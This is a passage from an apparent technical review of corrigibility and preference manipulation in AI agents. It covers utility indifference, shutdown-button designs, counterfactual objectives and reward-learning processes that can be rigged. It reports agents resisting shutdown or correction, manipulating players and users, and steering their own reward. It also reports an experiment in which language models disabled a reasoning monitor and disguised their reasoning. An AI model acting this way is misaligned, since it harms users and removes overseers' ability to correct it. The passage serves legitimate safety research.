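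The other criticism is that such an agent doesn't prepare for predictable changes. For example, it sells the cot of a user who plans to have a second child next year, because nobody needs a cot today. In the ten-move example, this lowers the score by 4 points, from 6 to 2. If the rocks couldn't be removed, it would lower the score by 8.

Still, some of this waste comes from errors the agent didn't cause. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the first reward function was a mistake, and an agent that reverses course after a correction is doing what its designers want. They could have avoided the reversal only by getting the reward function right at the start. A correctable agent has to be willing to abandon its plans, so some of its effort will sometimes be wasted.

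It is still an open question whether an agent can stay correctable and also prepare for a change in the user's preferences. Most recent designs keep the agent correctable but give up the preparation. In an early example, Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), pressing a button switches the agent to a new objective. Holtman compensates the agent for the reward it loses by the switch and cancels the reward it could expect from the new objective. In his toy simulation, the agent stops lobbying for or against the button press. However, cancelling the expected reward also removes the agent's incentive to prepare for the switch.

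Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a method that applies to almost any goal. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, so it gains nothing from more expensive ways of preventing one. Each action then gets the score

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1).$$

Here $a_0$ means taking the action and refusing updates, and $a_1$ means taking the same action and accepting them. $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the total reward expected under the original goal $G$ if the agent refused. The score includes this term whether or not the agent refuses, but adds the small bonus $\delta$ only if it accepts. The agent maximises this score one action at a time, so it acts as if it will never be updated and then lets the update happen.

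Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance up to the first update request, provided that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it holds. The theorem holds in the ten-move example, where the transformed agent gets four rocks in four moves, the best possible start by the original preference. It then accepts the change and finishes with a score of 2. All 4 points are lost after the period that the theorem covers.

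The loss follows from how Hudson defines corrigibility. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update. An agent that stores diamonds because it expects its goal to change to collecting diamonds fails this definition, since it would store rocks if its current goal were guaranteed to last. An agent can prepare for a later preference and still count as corrigible only if its original goal already values that preference.

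Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. Hudson gave the models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave the ordinary goal of passing the tests and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73.4% of cases. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models still cheated 92.2% of the time, because the method leaves the original goal in place. The result suggests models can follow such an objective when they read it in a prompt. The experiment didn't measure what happens to half-finished work after an update.

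Sophisticated choice also underlies a well-known argument that agents will resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button. One of the theorem's six assumptions is backward induction, in which the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses that prediction to choose now. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome where nobody presses the button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

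Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down, which gives the agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cares about human preferences may also count defying people as bad in itself. This reply is good when the user is correcting a mistake, but weaker when the user's tastes have changed. A user who has grown tired of rocks provides no evidence that rocks were bad by the old preference, so an agent devoted to that preference learns only that it has little time left to pursue it. Thorstad's point about defiance still helps in this case, if designers can build an agent that counts defying people as bad.

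Thorstad also argues that some remedies sacrifice too much performance. One group trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter games. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, an ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, so its loss grows without limit as designers add coins that it can reach only in a longer game. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies it.

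That evidence would miss sophisticated agents. The *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests measure whether AI agents comply with a shutdown request after it arrives. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. A TI-considering agent would do this if it could, so good results on such tests can't rule out such manipulation.

### Anticipating the user without guarding the forecast

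Everitt and colleagues propose a way to get both preparation and correctability. Their proposal starts with an agent that tries to maximise an intended reward function it can't observe, and treats the user's updates as evidence about that function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, if this agent knows that the user's update is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It has no reason to resist the update. Under adapted versions of the three assumptions, its only control incentive on what the user tells it is to make that information more revealing. Because it is uncertain about what it will learn, it can also plan for several possible reward functions and avoid actions that would turn out badly under any of them.

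The agent can still go wrong. It might interrogate the user to learn faster. It also relies on its designers' model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and if the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise. (Scoring the agent by a counterfactual reward function avoids specifying that model, but such an agent may ignore real updates too.)

The proposed combination uses the learning agent but makes it TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. The agent still anticipates what the user will want, but it has no reason to protect the learning process from changes. If it starts to dismiss corrections, the user can replace that process with one that outputs the latest reward function, which makes the agent an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

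In the ten-move example, a learner that correctly predicts the switch to diamonds gets 6. Suppose it wrongly expects the user to keep wanting rocks, and dismisses the user's complaints until the user replaces the learning process after move six. By then the area contains six rocks, and the four remaining moves bring the score up only to −2. If $p$ is the chance that the learner predicts correctly, its average score is $6p - 2(1 - p) = 8p - 2$, which beats the simpler agent's 2 only when $p$ is above one half. A quicker replacement lowers that threshold, since each move of delay reduces the score by 2 points. Everitt and colleagues describe the combination only in outline and report no test of it.

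Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed intended task, so the agent has one reward function to discover. That assumption fits a user who corrects a mistake better than one who changes their mind. If a user wanted rocks and later wants diamonds, there are two reward functions, and the designers must decide how much weight to give each before the agent can plan for both.

The learning process must also be uninfluenceable, meaning that its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. This is achievable for a fixed task, because nothing the agent does alters what the designers intended. But when an assistant predicts a user's tastes next year, its own recommendations will affect those tastes. A user who is offered astronomy lessons may come to want a telescope, while one who is offered cat posts probably won't. To keep the prediction independent of the agent's actions, designers would have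 to predict the tastes the user would have without the agent's influence.

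## When the counterfactual user is impossible or unlikely

An agent that scores its actions by what an uninfluenced user would do has to learn about that user from real people, and sometimes no real person resembles that user. The agent then has to guess, and a wrong guess can bring back the manipulation its designers meant to remove.

### Replacing one variable and keeping the rest

The designers want to know what the user would do if their opinions had their original value and everything else followed from the agent's real action. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, write this as a rule for reusing what the agent has already learned. Let $\pi$ be the agent's action, $A_0$ the user's original opinions, $A$ their opinions after the action, and $U$ the utility. The counterfactual utility $U_c$ is given by

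$$P(U_c = u \mid \pi = p, A_0 = a_0) := P(U = u \mid \pi = p, A = a_0).$$

Scoring action $p$ for a user who started with opinions $a_0$ means looking up what happened with users who received $p$ and held opinions $a_0$ afterwards.

The lookup fails if no such users exist. In Holtman's panda example, everyone who clicks on the first panda post becomes an enthusiast, so the records contain nobody who has clicked on one panda post and is still lukewarm about the next. The figure of 0.66 clicks rested on the assumption that such a person would click with probability 0.4, as a newcomer does. This is sensible, but the agent couldn't have learned it from its data.

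The phrase "everything else" also needs to be defined. Armstrong and Gorman compare it to a partial derivative, which has no meaning until someone specifies which other variables stay constant.

### Two swords

Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. An agent picks an opponent for each new player. A player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may blame the weapon for the defeat and buy one. (Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this kind of matchmaking.)

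The shop sells a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom, which has sparkles and sound effects, costs far more and is no better in a fight. New players know the two are equally good. The agent can choose an opponent who has either sword. Suppose the longsword costs 2 and the flashy sword costs 10.

The match can change the player's knowledge of how to play and their ranking of the weapons, which is the delicate state here. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful.

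| Opponent's weapon | Ranking afterwards | Knowledge afterwards | Real payment | Payment predicted from original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords equal | Swords are useful | 2 | 2 |
| Flashy sword | Flashy sword better | Swords are useful | 10 | 2 |

An agent that maximises real payments picks the opponent with the flashy sword. An agent that uses the original ranking expects players to buy the cheaper sword either way, so it gains nothing by misleading them. It can fill in the last cell from its records, because the players who faced the longsword have both the old ranking and the same knowledge. The construction works, but the two opponents are now tied, so the agent has no reason to avoid the one with the flashy sword.

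### A sword and a mace

The opponent could instead carry a mace that is as flashy as the sword and still no better than the longsword. But players handle a mace differently, and a player who watches an expert use one starts to learn how. This opponent therefore changes both the player's ranking and their skill.

To score that opponent, the agent has to predict what a player would buy with the new skill and the old ranking. No such player exists. Everyone who has watched the mace win has picked up some skill with it and also overrates it. Two models of the players fit the records perfectly:

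| Player | Observed payment | Model in which ranking determines purchases | Model in which skill determines purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking, sword skill | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overrates the mace, mace skill | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Old ranking, mace skill | None | 2 | 10 |

With the ranking model, the agent behaves as its designers intended. With the skill model, it predicts a payment of 10 for the opponent with the mace and always picks that opponent, as it would have with its original objective.

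There are also many models in between. Let $r$ be 1 if the player overrates the mace and 0 otherwise, let $k$ be 1 if the player has learned to use it, and let

$$\text{payment} = 2 + 8\,[\,w k + (1 - w)\, r\,].$$

Every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 fits the records, because $k$ and $r$ are always equal, and adding more players of the same kind wouldn't change this. For the missing player, with $k = 1$ and $r = 0$, the prediction is $2 + 8w$, so the agent keeps pushing the mace unless $w$ is exactly 0. Ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients, would split the credit equally by setting $w$ to one half.

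Ranking and skill have mutual information, so knowing one helps predict the other. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this will generally undermine the construction. Even an agent with no data on rankings will notice that players with mace skills spend more, because the action that taught them the skill also misled them. Adding the ranking data and holding the rankings at their original value could cancel that correlation, but there is no general reason to expect it to cancel completely.

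Under the skill model, which might also be true, players buy the mace because they have learned to enjoy using it. The designers classed skill as something the agent may influence, so in that case they would want the agent to get credit for the sale. They can't tell from the records whether the agent sells maces by teaching people or by misleading them.

An operator could try to create the missing players, for example with a tutorial in which beginners practise with the mace and nobody beats them with it. If their ranking stayed the same, their purchases would provide the missing evidence. But people often come to prefer what they know how to use, so the practice may change their ranking too. Skill would then affect purchases by two routes, one that the score should count and one that it should not. This is the structure behind the theorem that Farquhar and colleagues cite on effects that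 experiments can't identify.

### When the evidence comes from a few artists

Real players differ, so a large game would probably have a few with the right combination. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who keeps the old ranking because they don't notice how powerful the weapons are, but buys the mace because it looks good. The agent would then plan its treatment of every player around this artist.

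Suppose 10,000 players have lost to the mace and only ten of them have kept their old ranking. If eight of the ten are artists who pay 10 and the other two pay 2, the average is 8.4, and the agent sends mace-wielding opponents to everyone. If the ten are instead veterans who never spend money, the average is 0, and the agent sends those opponents to nobody. How the agent treats all 10,000 players therefore depends on just ten of them. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that such an agent becomes unpredictable and could behave sensibly or crazily.

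More data would give the agent a better estimate of how artists behave, but the designers wanted to know how a typical player would behave if their old ranking were restored. The lookup rule selects people who kept their ranking, and people who resist an influence that works on nearly everyone else are likely to be unusual in other ways.

The rule can even reward the agent for changing people. Suppose that half the players always spend 10 and the other half always spend 2. An opponent who changes nobody's ranking scores 6, the average over all players. A second opponent changes the ranking of the low spenders only, without affecting what they buy. Only the high spenders keep their ranking, so this opponent scores 10. The agent picks the second opponent and changes the ranking of half its players, with no gain in sales.

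Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* (2021) calls this an "evidential" counterfactual, because it conditions on the variable as if it were evidence. A "causal" counterfactual sets the variable directly and ignores whatever normally determines it. It describes a typical player with a restored ranking, so it avoids the artists. But the agent needs a causal model to compute it, and in the mace example the records support both models equally.

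Causal counterfactuals also have trouble with evidence from the real world. Armstrong's example is a juror who hears a journalist blurt out that the accused took part in a brawl. The judge tells the jury to reason as if the accused hadn't. If the juror sets "took part in the brawl" to false and keeps everything else they have observed, they must explain why the journalist mentioned a brawl and why the judge reacted. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain both, but would also suggest he is innocent, which the judge did not mean to imply.

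Armstrong suggests looking for the closest world in which the assumption would be unremarkable, even if that means setting aside some true observations. The juror would imagine a trial in which the journalist never spoke. In the game, the closest ordinary world in which a player keeps the old ranking is probably one where the player never saw the mace win. The player wouldn't have learned to use the mace in that world either, so the agent gets no credit for the lesson.

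### An agent that must deny what it sees

*JFK was not assassinated* (Armstrong, 2016) describes an agent that must keep a false assumption despite accumulating evidence against it. The agent gives the assassination of President Kennedy a prior probability of zero, so no evidence can persuade it that he was killed. Before the shooting, it would send the bodyguards home. Just afterwards, it would conclude that the films were fake and the witnesses deluded.

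Over time it would behave more normally. It would notice that the supposed conspiracy never slips up and start to expect the next document to support the claim of an assassination too. After a very thorough investigation, it might settle on a single miracle, in which the gunman missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes. Its predictions about the future would then be almost the same as anyone else's. In a comment on the post, Armstrong adds that the agent is furthest from the truth after a moderate amount of investigation.

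A recommender could go through similar stages if its designers made it assume that the user's taste never changes but let it keep learning about everything else. Suppose it assumes a user is lukewarm about pandas, with a 0.4 chance of clicking on any panda post, and the user then clicks on 20 in a row. The chance of this is about one in 91 million, so the recommender would do better to infer that someone else, who loves pandas, is using the account. It would then show more pandas, and it would have a reason to bring the "other person" back. Although the designers fixed the taste variable, the recommender would have reconstructed taste under another name, much as the skill model does in the game.

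A predictor that stops learning before the agent starts work would avoid this. It would keep predicting a click rate of 0.4 no matter how many panda posts the user clicked on.

### Betting that an event won't happen

Researchers working on off switches had already met a version of this problem. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. A system with plans of its own would try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong's remedy adjusts the system's utility so that, on average, it values worlds where the explosives go off exactly as much as worlds where they don't. The system then has no reason to interfere with the explosives.

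Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out what such an agent would do about a shutdown button. The agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a shutdown utility function $U_S$. If someone presses the button after the agent takes action $a$, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction,

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

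The correction makes an action's average score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the score for each action is $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a]$. Soares and colleagues prove that before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that believes nobody will press it.

This leads to strange behaviour. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent scores this plan at 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. The recommender that changed the low spenders made the same mistake by shifting bad outcomes into cases that its score leaves out.

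An agent like this also accepts terrible bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does. A paperclip-maximising agent built to Soares and colleagues' formula accepts this bet no matter how likely someone is to press the button.

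A recommender that ignores changes in taste can make the same sort of bet. In the version of the panda example where the first click has probability 0.6, the agent shows pandas and three users in five become enthusiasts. Suppose an advertiser offers the agent 0.1 points for each user who is still lukewarm afterwards but deducts 100 points for each one who isn't. The agent scores the offer as if every user's taste stayed the same, so it calculates a gain of 0.1 points per user and accepts. In fact, it loses about 60 points per user on average.

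The post also proves that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Its example is a war between Northland and Southland that one of them must win. An agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 extra for carrying a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier's destination and bet | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Average |
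|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

An agent that bets sensibly prefers the higher average payoff whenever two actions leave the odds of the war the same. So it bets on Southland if the courier is going to Northland, and on Northland if he is going to Southland. An agent that is indifferent to who wins prefers any action that pays more whichever side wins. So if it bets on Southland, it prefers the courier to go to Southland, because this saves the fee of 0.1, and if it bets on Northland, it prefers him to go to Northland for the same reason. These four preferences form a circle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions in every situation. If "Northland wins" is replaced with "the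 user's taste changes", designers have to accept an agent that either has some interest in the change or plans somewhat foolishly around it. The proof doesn't determine how bad the foolish plans must be, and the post suggests looking for designs that keep them within limits.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat the odd bets as useful in some cases. They call it "effective disbelief" when an agent acts as if an event could never happen, and they restrict the method to events whose probability the agent can't influence. That restriction excludes the arm, but also a user's tastes, which a recommender influences all the time.

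### Ignoring a channel and the warnings about it

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, tried a different rule, based on an idea of Chris Olah's. Suppose the channel is a button. The agent uses the actual probability that the button is pressed under its own policy, but compares actions as if none of them affected that probability. A policy is acceptable only if it is still the best choice under this comparison.

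In Taylor's example, an agent has four options:

- shut down at once
- press its own shutdown button and then shut down
- make ten paperclips, which leads a human to press the button
- destroy the button and make nine paperclips

The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button. If someone presses it, the first option is worth 10, the second 5 and the others nothing. No single option is stable. If the agent plans to shut down, nobody will press the button, and on that assumption making ten paperclips looks better. If it plans to make ten paperclips, someone will press the button, and then shutting down looks better. The only stable policy is to choose between these two with equal odds. The agent scores this policy at 5. It leaves the button alone, but its real utility is always 0, because it shuts down when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips when someone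 does.

A comment on Taylor's post describes a further loss. An agent sees a coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and someone then presses the button only if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. Each is worth nothing otherwise. An agent that followed the coin would average 2.5. Taylor's rule treats the button as independent of the coin, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. Another commenter replied that this is what the designers asked for, since the coin matters only through the button. But an assistant with this objective would also ignore a user's remark that they were about to give up meat.

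Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, raises the suspicion that an agent following Taylor's rule might treat the real world as very improbable, because it can't take into account how the button is really correlated with other things.

### Whether the mace is only a side effect

Everitt replied to Armstrong and Gorman that a control incentive doesn't cover influence that is a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

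The game supports Armstrong's point. Suppose there are 20 flashy weapons, each with its own fighting style, and players actually buy them because the matches are misleading. With the skill model, the agent learns which style goes with the highest payments and picks that opponent, so it finds the most misleading of the 20 matches without using the ranking. Everitt's definition still holds because no path in the agent's model runs through the ranking, but the influence is as finely tuned as deliberate manipulation would be.

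This weakens the argument that users with stable preferences are safe once the agent has no incentive to influence them. A puzzle box can withstand random handling, but the agent's actions in the game aren't random. Farquhar and colleagues accept that mutual information can lead an agent to influence a delicate state systematically without an incentive to do so. They leave these "incentivized side-effects" to future work.

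### Freezing the skill as well

Holtman objected to Armstrong and Gorman's diagram of the game. It lets the opponent affect purchases only through the player's ranking and skill, but an opponent who stole all the player's possessions would also raise sales, because the player would have to replace them. Holtman added an arrow for such effects and another from skill to ranking. He then applied the counterfactual to skill too, so that the agent predicts purchases from the player's original ranking and skill.

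This removes the agent's reason to push the mace in the example. Skill can no longer stand in for the ranking, because both have their original values. But the match could also change the player's mood, their friends in the game or how long they play, and any of these could stand in for the ranking instead. Holtman says that designers can keep finding such variables and treating them the same way, but that each one leaves the agent less able to raise sales by any means. He points out that choosing opponents with a random number generator would have the same result with less trouble.

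The remedy also removes the agent's incentive to improve the player's skill, which was the part of the player it was allowed to improve. With skill frozen, the agent has no reason to prefer an opponent from whom a beginner can learn. A maths tutor built this way would not be rewarded for teaching fractions. Rewarding that teaching seemed safe earlier because skill and taste looked separable.

### Leaving the counterfactual to chance

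Armstrong's own remedy is to build the counterfactual around a random future event. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he describes a question-answering system whose answers pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone reads them. The designers reward the system only when an answer is erased. The system correctly assigns a very high probability to people reading its answer, but it has no incentive to manipulate them, because no reader can affect its reward.

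The event is independent of everything the agent does beforehand, so it has no mutual information with the present. The worlds in which it happens are rare but otherwise ordinary, with no conspiracy needed to explain them. Armstrong prefers the event to depend on a quantum measurement rather than on a fact the agent doesn't know, because the agent might learn the fact. If the agent worked out that the event was impossible, calculating its adjusted utility could require dividing zero by zero.

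Commenters on the Kennedy post doubted that this is safe for long. If an agent cares only about worlds where nobody reads its message, and then sees people react to it, the agent might look for some hidden way they could have learned its content without reading it. Armstrong agreed that the agent's behaviour could change at that point. He suggested resetting question-answering systems after each message, but an assistant that works with someone for years would need another solution.

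A random device could help a recommender too, by sometimes removing all the earlier posts from a sequence. This would supply the one-post users that Carey and colleagues suggested learning from. Because the device picks these users at random, they would be typical users rather than artists.

In the game, the device could cancel the match, and the player would then keep both their old ranking and their old skill. It couldn't give anyone the skill that comes from watching the mace win without also changing their opinion of the mace. Canceled matches also wouldn't help the agent choose an opponent, because every opponent leads to the same purchases when there is no match. The agent would do no better than if it chose with Holtman's random number generator.

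## Obeying the user's earlier or hypothetical preferences

Suppose an agent knows exactly what its user would want if it had not influenced them. This could mean what the user wanted before the agent started work, or what they would want today if the agent had done nothing. An agent that perfectly satisfies either set of preferences can still make the actual user miserable, and it may ignore the user's good reasons for changing their mind.

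### Grading everything by the first day's preferences

In the DR-MDP, the model in which the user's reward function can change, the initial-reward objective is

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

This objective scores every later step using the user's cognitive state at the start, $\theta_0$. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares this to a common way of building AI systems, in which developers learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train an agent to maximise it. Scoring this way is appealing because changing the user's preferences can't raise the score, so the agent seems to have no reason to change them.

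This objective differs slightly from using a frozen user model. Holtman's cat-showing recommender predicted what the original user would click on. An initial-reward agent predicts that the user will act on whatever preferences they have at the time, and uses the original preferences only to evaluate the results. Changes in the user can therefore still matter to the agent.

One result is lock-in. The therapy chatbot from the earlier example learned on the first day that Charlie approved of some of his unhealthy habits of thought. Suppose that after three months he starts to doubt one of them. His first-day preferences still determine the score, so a session that encourages the doubt scores badly and one that talks him out of it scores well. The chatbot therefore has a reason to oppose the kind of change that people go to therapy for. The term "lock-in" comes from discussions of whole societies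 getting stuck with one set of values, and the paper applies it to a single person.

An agent that follows a user's earlier preferences can actively lock them in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, the agent keeps showing him conspiracy content. If he later recovers by chance, it converts him back against his wishes. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if the developers ask him while he is converted, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

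The paper also describes a thought experiment based on the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. A person and a robot earn 25 points for each dish they complete. The person also gets $\theta$ points for each onion they put in a pot and $1 - \theta$ for each plate they deliver. Doing either task makes the person like it more. Each time they add an onion, $\theta$ moves halfway to 1, and each time they deliver a plate, $\theta$ halves.

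The person starts at $\theta = 0$, so they care about plates and not onions. They wander to the far side of the kitchen, where they could pick up an onion and bring it back with little extra effort, which would help the team's score. But carrying the onion would move $\theta$ to one half, and they would then spend more of their time on onions. That time has no value under their original preferences, so the robot has a reason to block the person's way to the onions.

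This gives the robot an incentive to control the person's preferences, because those preferences affect what the person does next. Agents that judged the future by their current reward function had the same problem when that function belonged to a person.

### The writer's curse

An initial-reward agent can also drive people away from the preferences it serves. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the paper's version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate the life and rate each further step of it at −10.

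Derek's original ambition favours poetry at every step, so the assistant gets him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs. After 100 steps of a life he hates, his own ratings add up to −1,000, while the assistant gets the maximum score. It would do the same if he rated each step at −10,000, because those ratings don't affect its score. The paper concludes that an initial-reward agent can perform arbitrarily badly as measured by the user's ratings at the time.

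The assistant gets no reward for making Derek hate poetry. His hatred is a side effect of the assistant helping him become a poet, as he wanted. A path-specific objective that held his ambition fixed would have the same result, because it would evaluate the assistant's actions as if Derek became a poet and still wanted to be one.

With the water drinker from the earlier table, the assistant changes his preference as a means of getting him to drink more, not as a side effect. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which he rates at −1. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the assistant can get him to two only by making him anxious enough to aim for three.

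| Target | Amount he drinks | Rating by original preferences | Rating by his preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

An initial-reward agent makes him anxious because that raises its score from −1 to 0. He is worse off, since he still misses his target and now worries about it too. A frozen user model would prevent this by predicting that he will keep aiming for two and drinking one whatever the agent does, so the agent would gain nothing by making him anxious.

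Someone could defend the assistant's treatment of Derek by saying that he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. That is a reasonable argument for helping him start, but a much weaker one for pushing him to continue, because by then he no longer wants to be a poet and knows far more about a poet's life than he did when he wanted to be one.

The agent could partly avoid this problem by adopting the user's current preferences at every step, as the agents that reversed their plans did. The assistant would encourage Derek until he came to hate poetry, and then stop. But the change wouldn't help Bob after his conversion, because he would then want more conspiracy content. It would help only users who don't want the agent's influence once their preferences have changed.

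### A second world without the agent

People change their minds without any help from an AI system, and the natural-shifts objective tries to keep up with them. It grades each step by the preferences the user would probably have had by then if the agent had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Every cognitive state $\theta$ gets a say in proportion to its probability under the no-op policy.

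If Bob starts converted, doing nothing returns him to his original state after one step. The first step is therefore scored by his converted preferences, and the rest by his original ones. Over ten steps, the agent shows the content once for 100 points and then does nothing for nine steps at 10 points each, for a total of 190. Bob recovers, whereas the initial-reward agent would keep him converted throughout. Charlie's chatbot improves in the same way if he would have come to question his habits on his own.

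The agent has to calculate the user's hypothetical preferences from the day it started work. If it recalculates them from the present at every step, it treats each step as its first, judges it by the converted Bob's preferences, and never stops.

This objective does not help Derek. Without the assistant, he would have kept wanting to be a poet and never tried it, so his hypothetical self approves of everything the assistant does to him. Similarly, the news site from the earlier examples shows clickbait because the agent evaluates it by the preferences of a reader who saw only ordinary news and so never became disillusioned.

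Everitt and colleagues describe a related design, the counterfactual reward function, for agents whose reward function the user can update. The designers fix in advance a safe policy that is meant to have very little influence on the updates. The agent then models two worlds, one in which it acts as it really does and one in which it follows the safe policy. Both worlds have the same chance events, so if a friend was going to lend the user a book anyway, the friend lends it in both. The agent uses the reward function from the second world to evaluate the states of the first.

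An agent that obeys the user's hypothetical preferences can't affect the hypothetical world, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind. Under the three assumptions discussed earlier, its only possible control incentive on the user's real reward function is to make that function better evidence about the hypothetical one.

The grid where the user corrects a mistaken reward for rocks shows the benefit. Suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the reward can predict that the user would have switched it to diamonds, so it goes straight for the diamonds even if the user isn't on its path.

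The agent can estimate the hypothetical updates from experience, as long as people respond in the same way in both worlds.

### Asking the mother or the father

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its instructions. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write an easy reward function and put that in. The designers can prevent this by telling the agent to maximise whatever the envelope *would have* contained if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put in its own note, but it can't learn from that note what the envelope would have contained.

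The paper defines two properties that separate these cases. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function $R$, given the full history $h$ of what the agent did and saw. The process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where $\mu$ is a possible environment, $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in, and $\eta$ is a fixed rule that assigns reward functions to environments. In words, facts about the world settle the right reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts.

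A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated. In the paper's chess example, a coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to try to win. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

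In the experiment, an agent plays a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. It moves around a small grid with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 per move. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A standard agent adopts the career named by whichever parent it asks first. Until it asks, it gives each reward function a weight of one half.

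The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have got by following a default policy of walking to the mother. The researchers treated her answer as correct and trained both agents 1,000 times in each of four situations.

| What the parents answer | Standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
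| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

Both processes are riggable. In the first situation, the standard agent already knows what the mother will answer, but it has to hear the answer for the banker's reward function to apply. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would leave it with the doctor's smaller reward. If it doesn't ask, it expects a reward of 4.9, which is half of 10, minus the penalty for a move.

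The third process is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to name either career. But the agent can choose whose answer counts, and it picks the father because he is closer. The standard process is uninfluenceable only in the last situation, where the parents always agree, and there the two agents behave identically.

The detour in the first situation is an example of what the paper calls sacrificing reward with certainty. Going straight to the money would have given 0.4 more reward under both reward functions. In a simpler version without the grid, asking the mother carries an extra penalty of 1. The agent still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her gives less reward both for a banker (9 instead of 10) and for a doctor (0 instead of 1).

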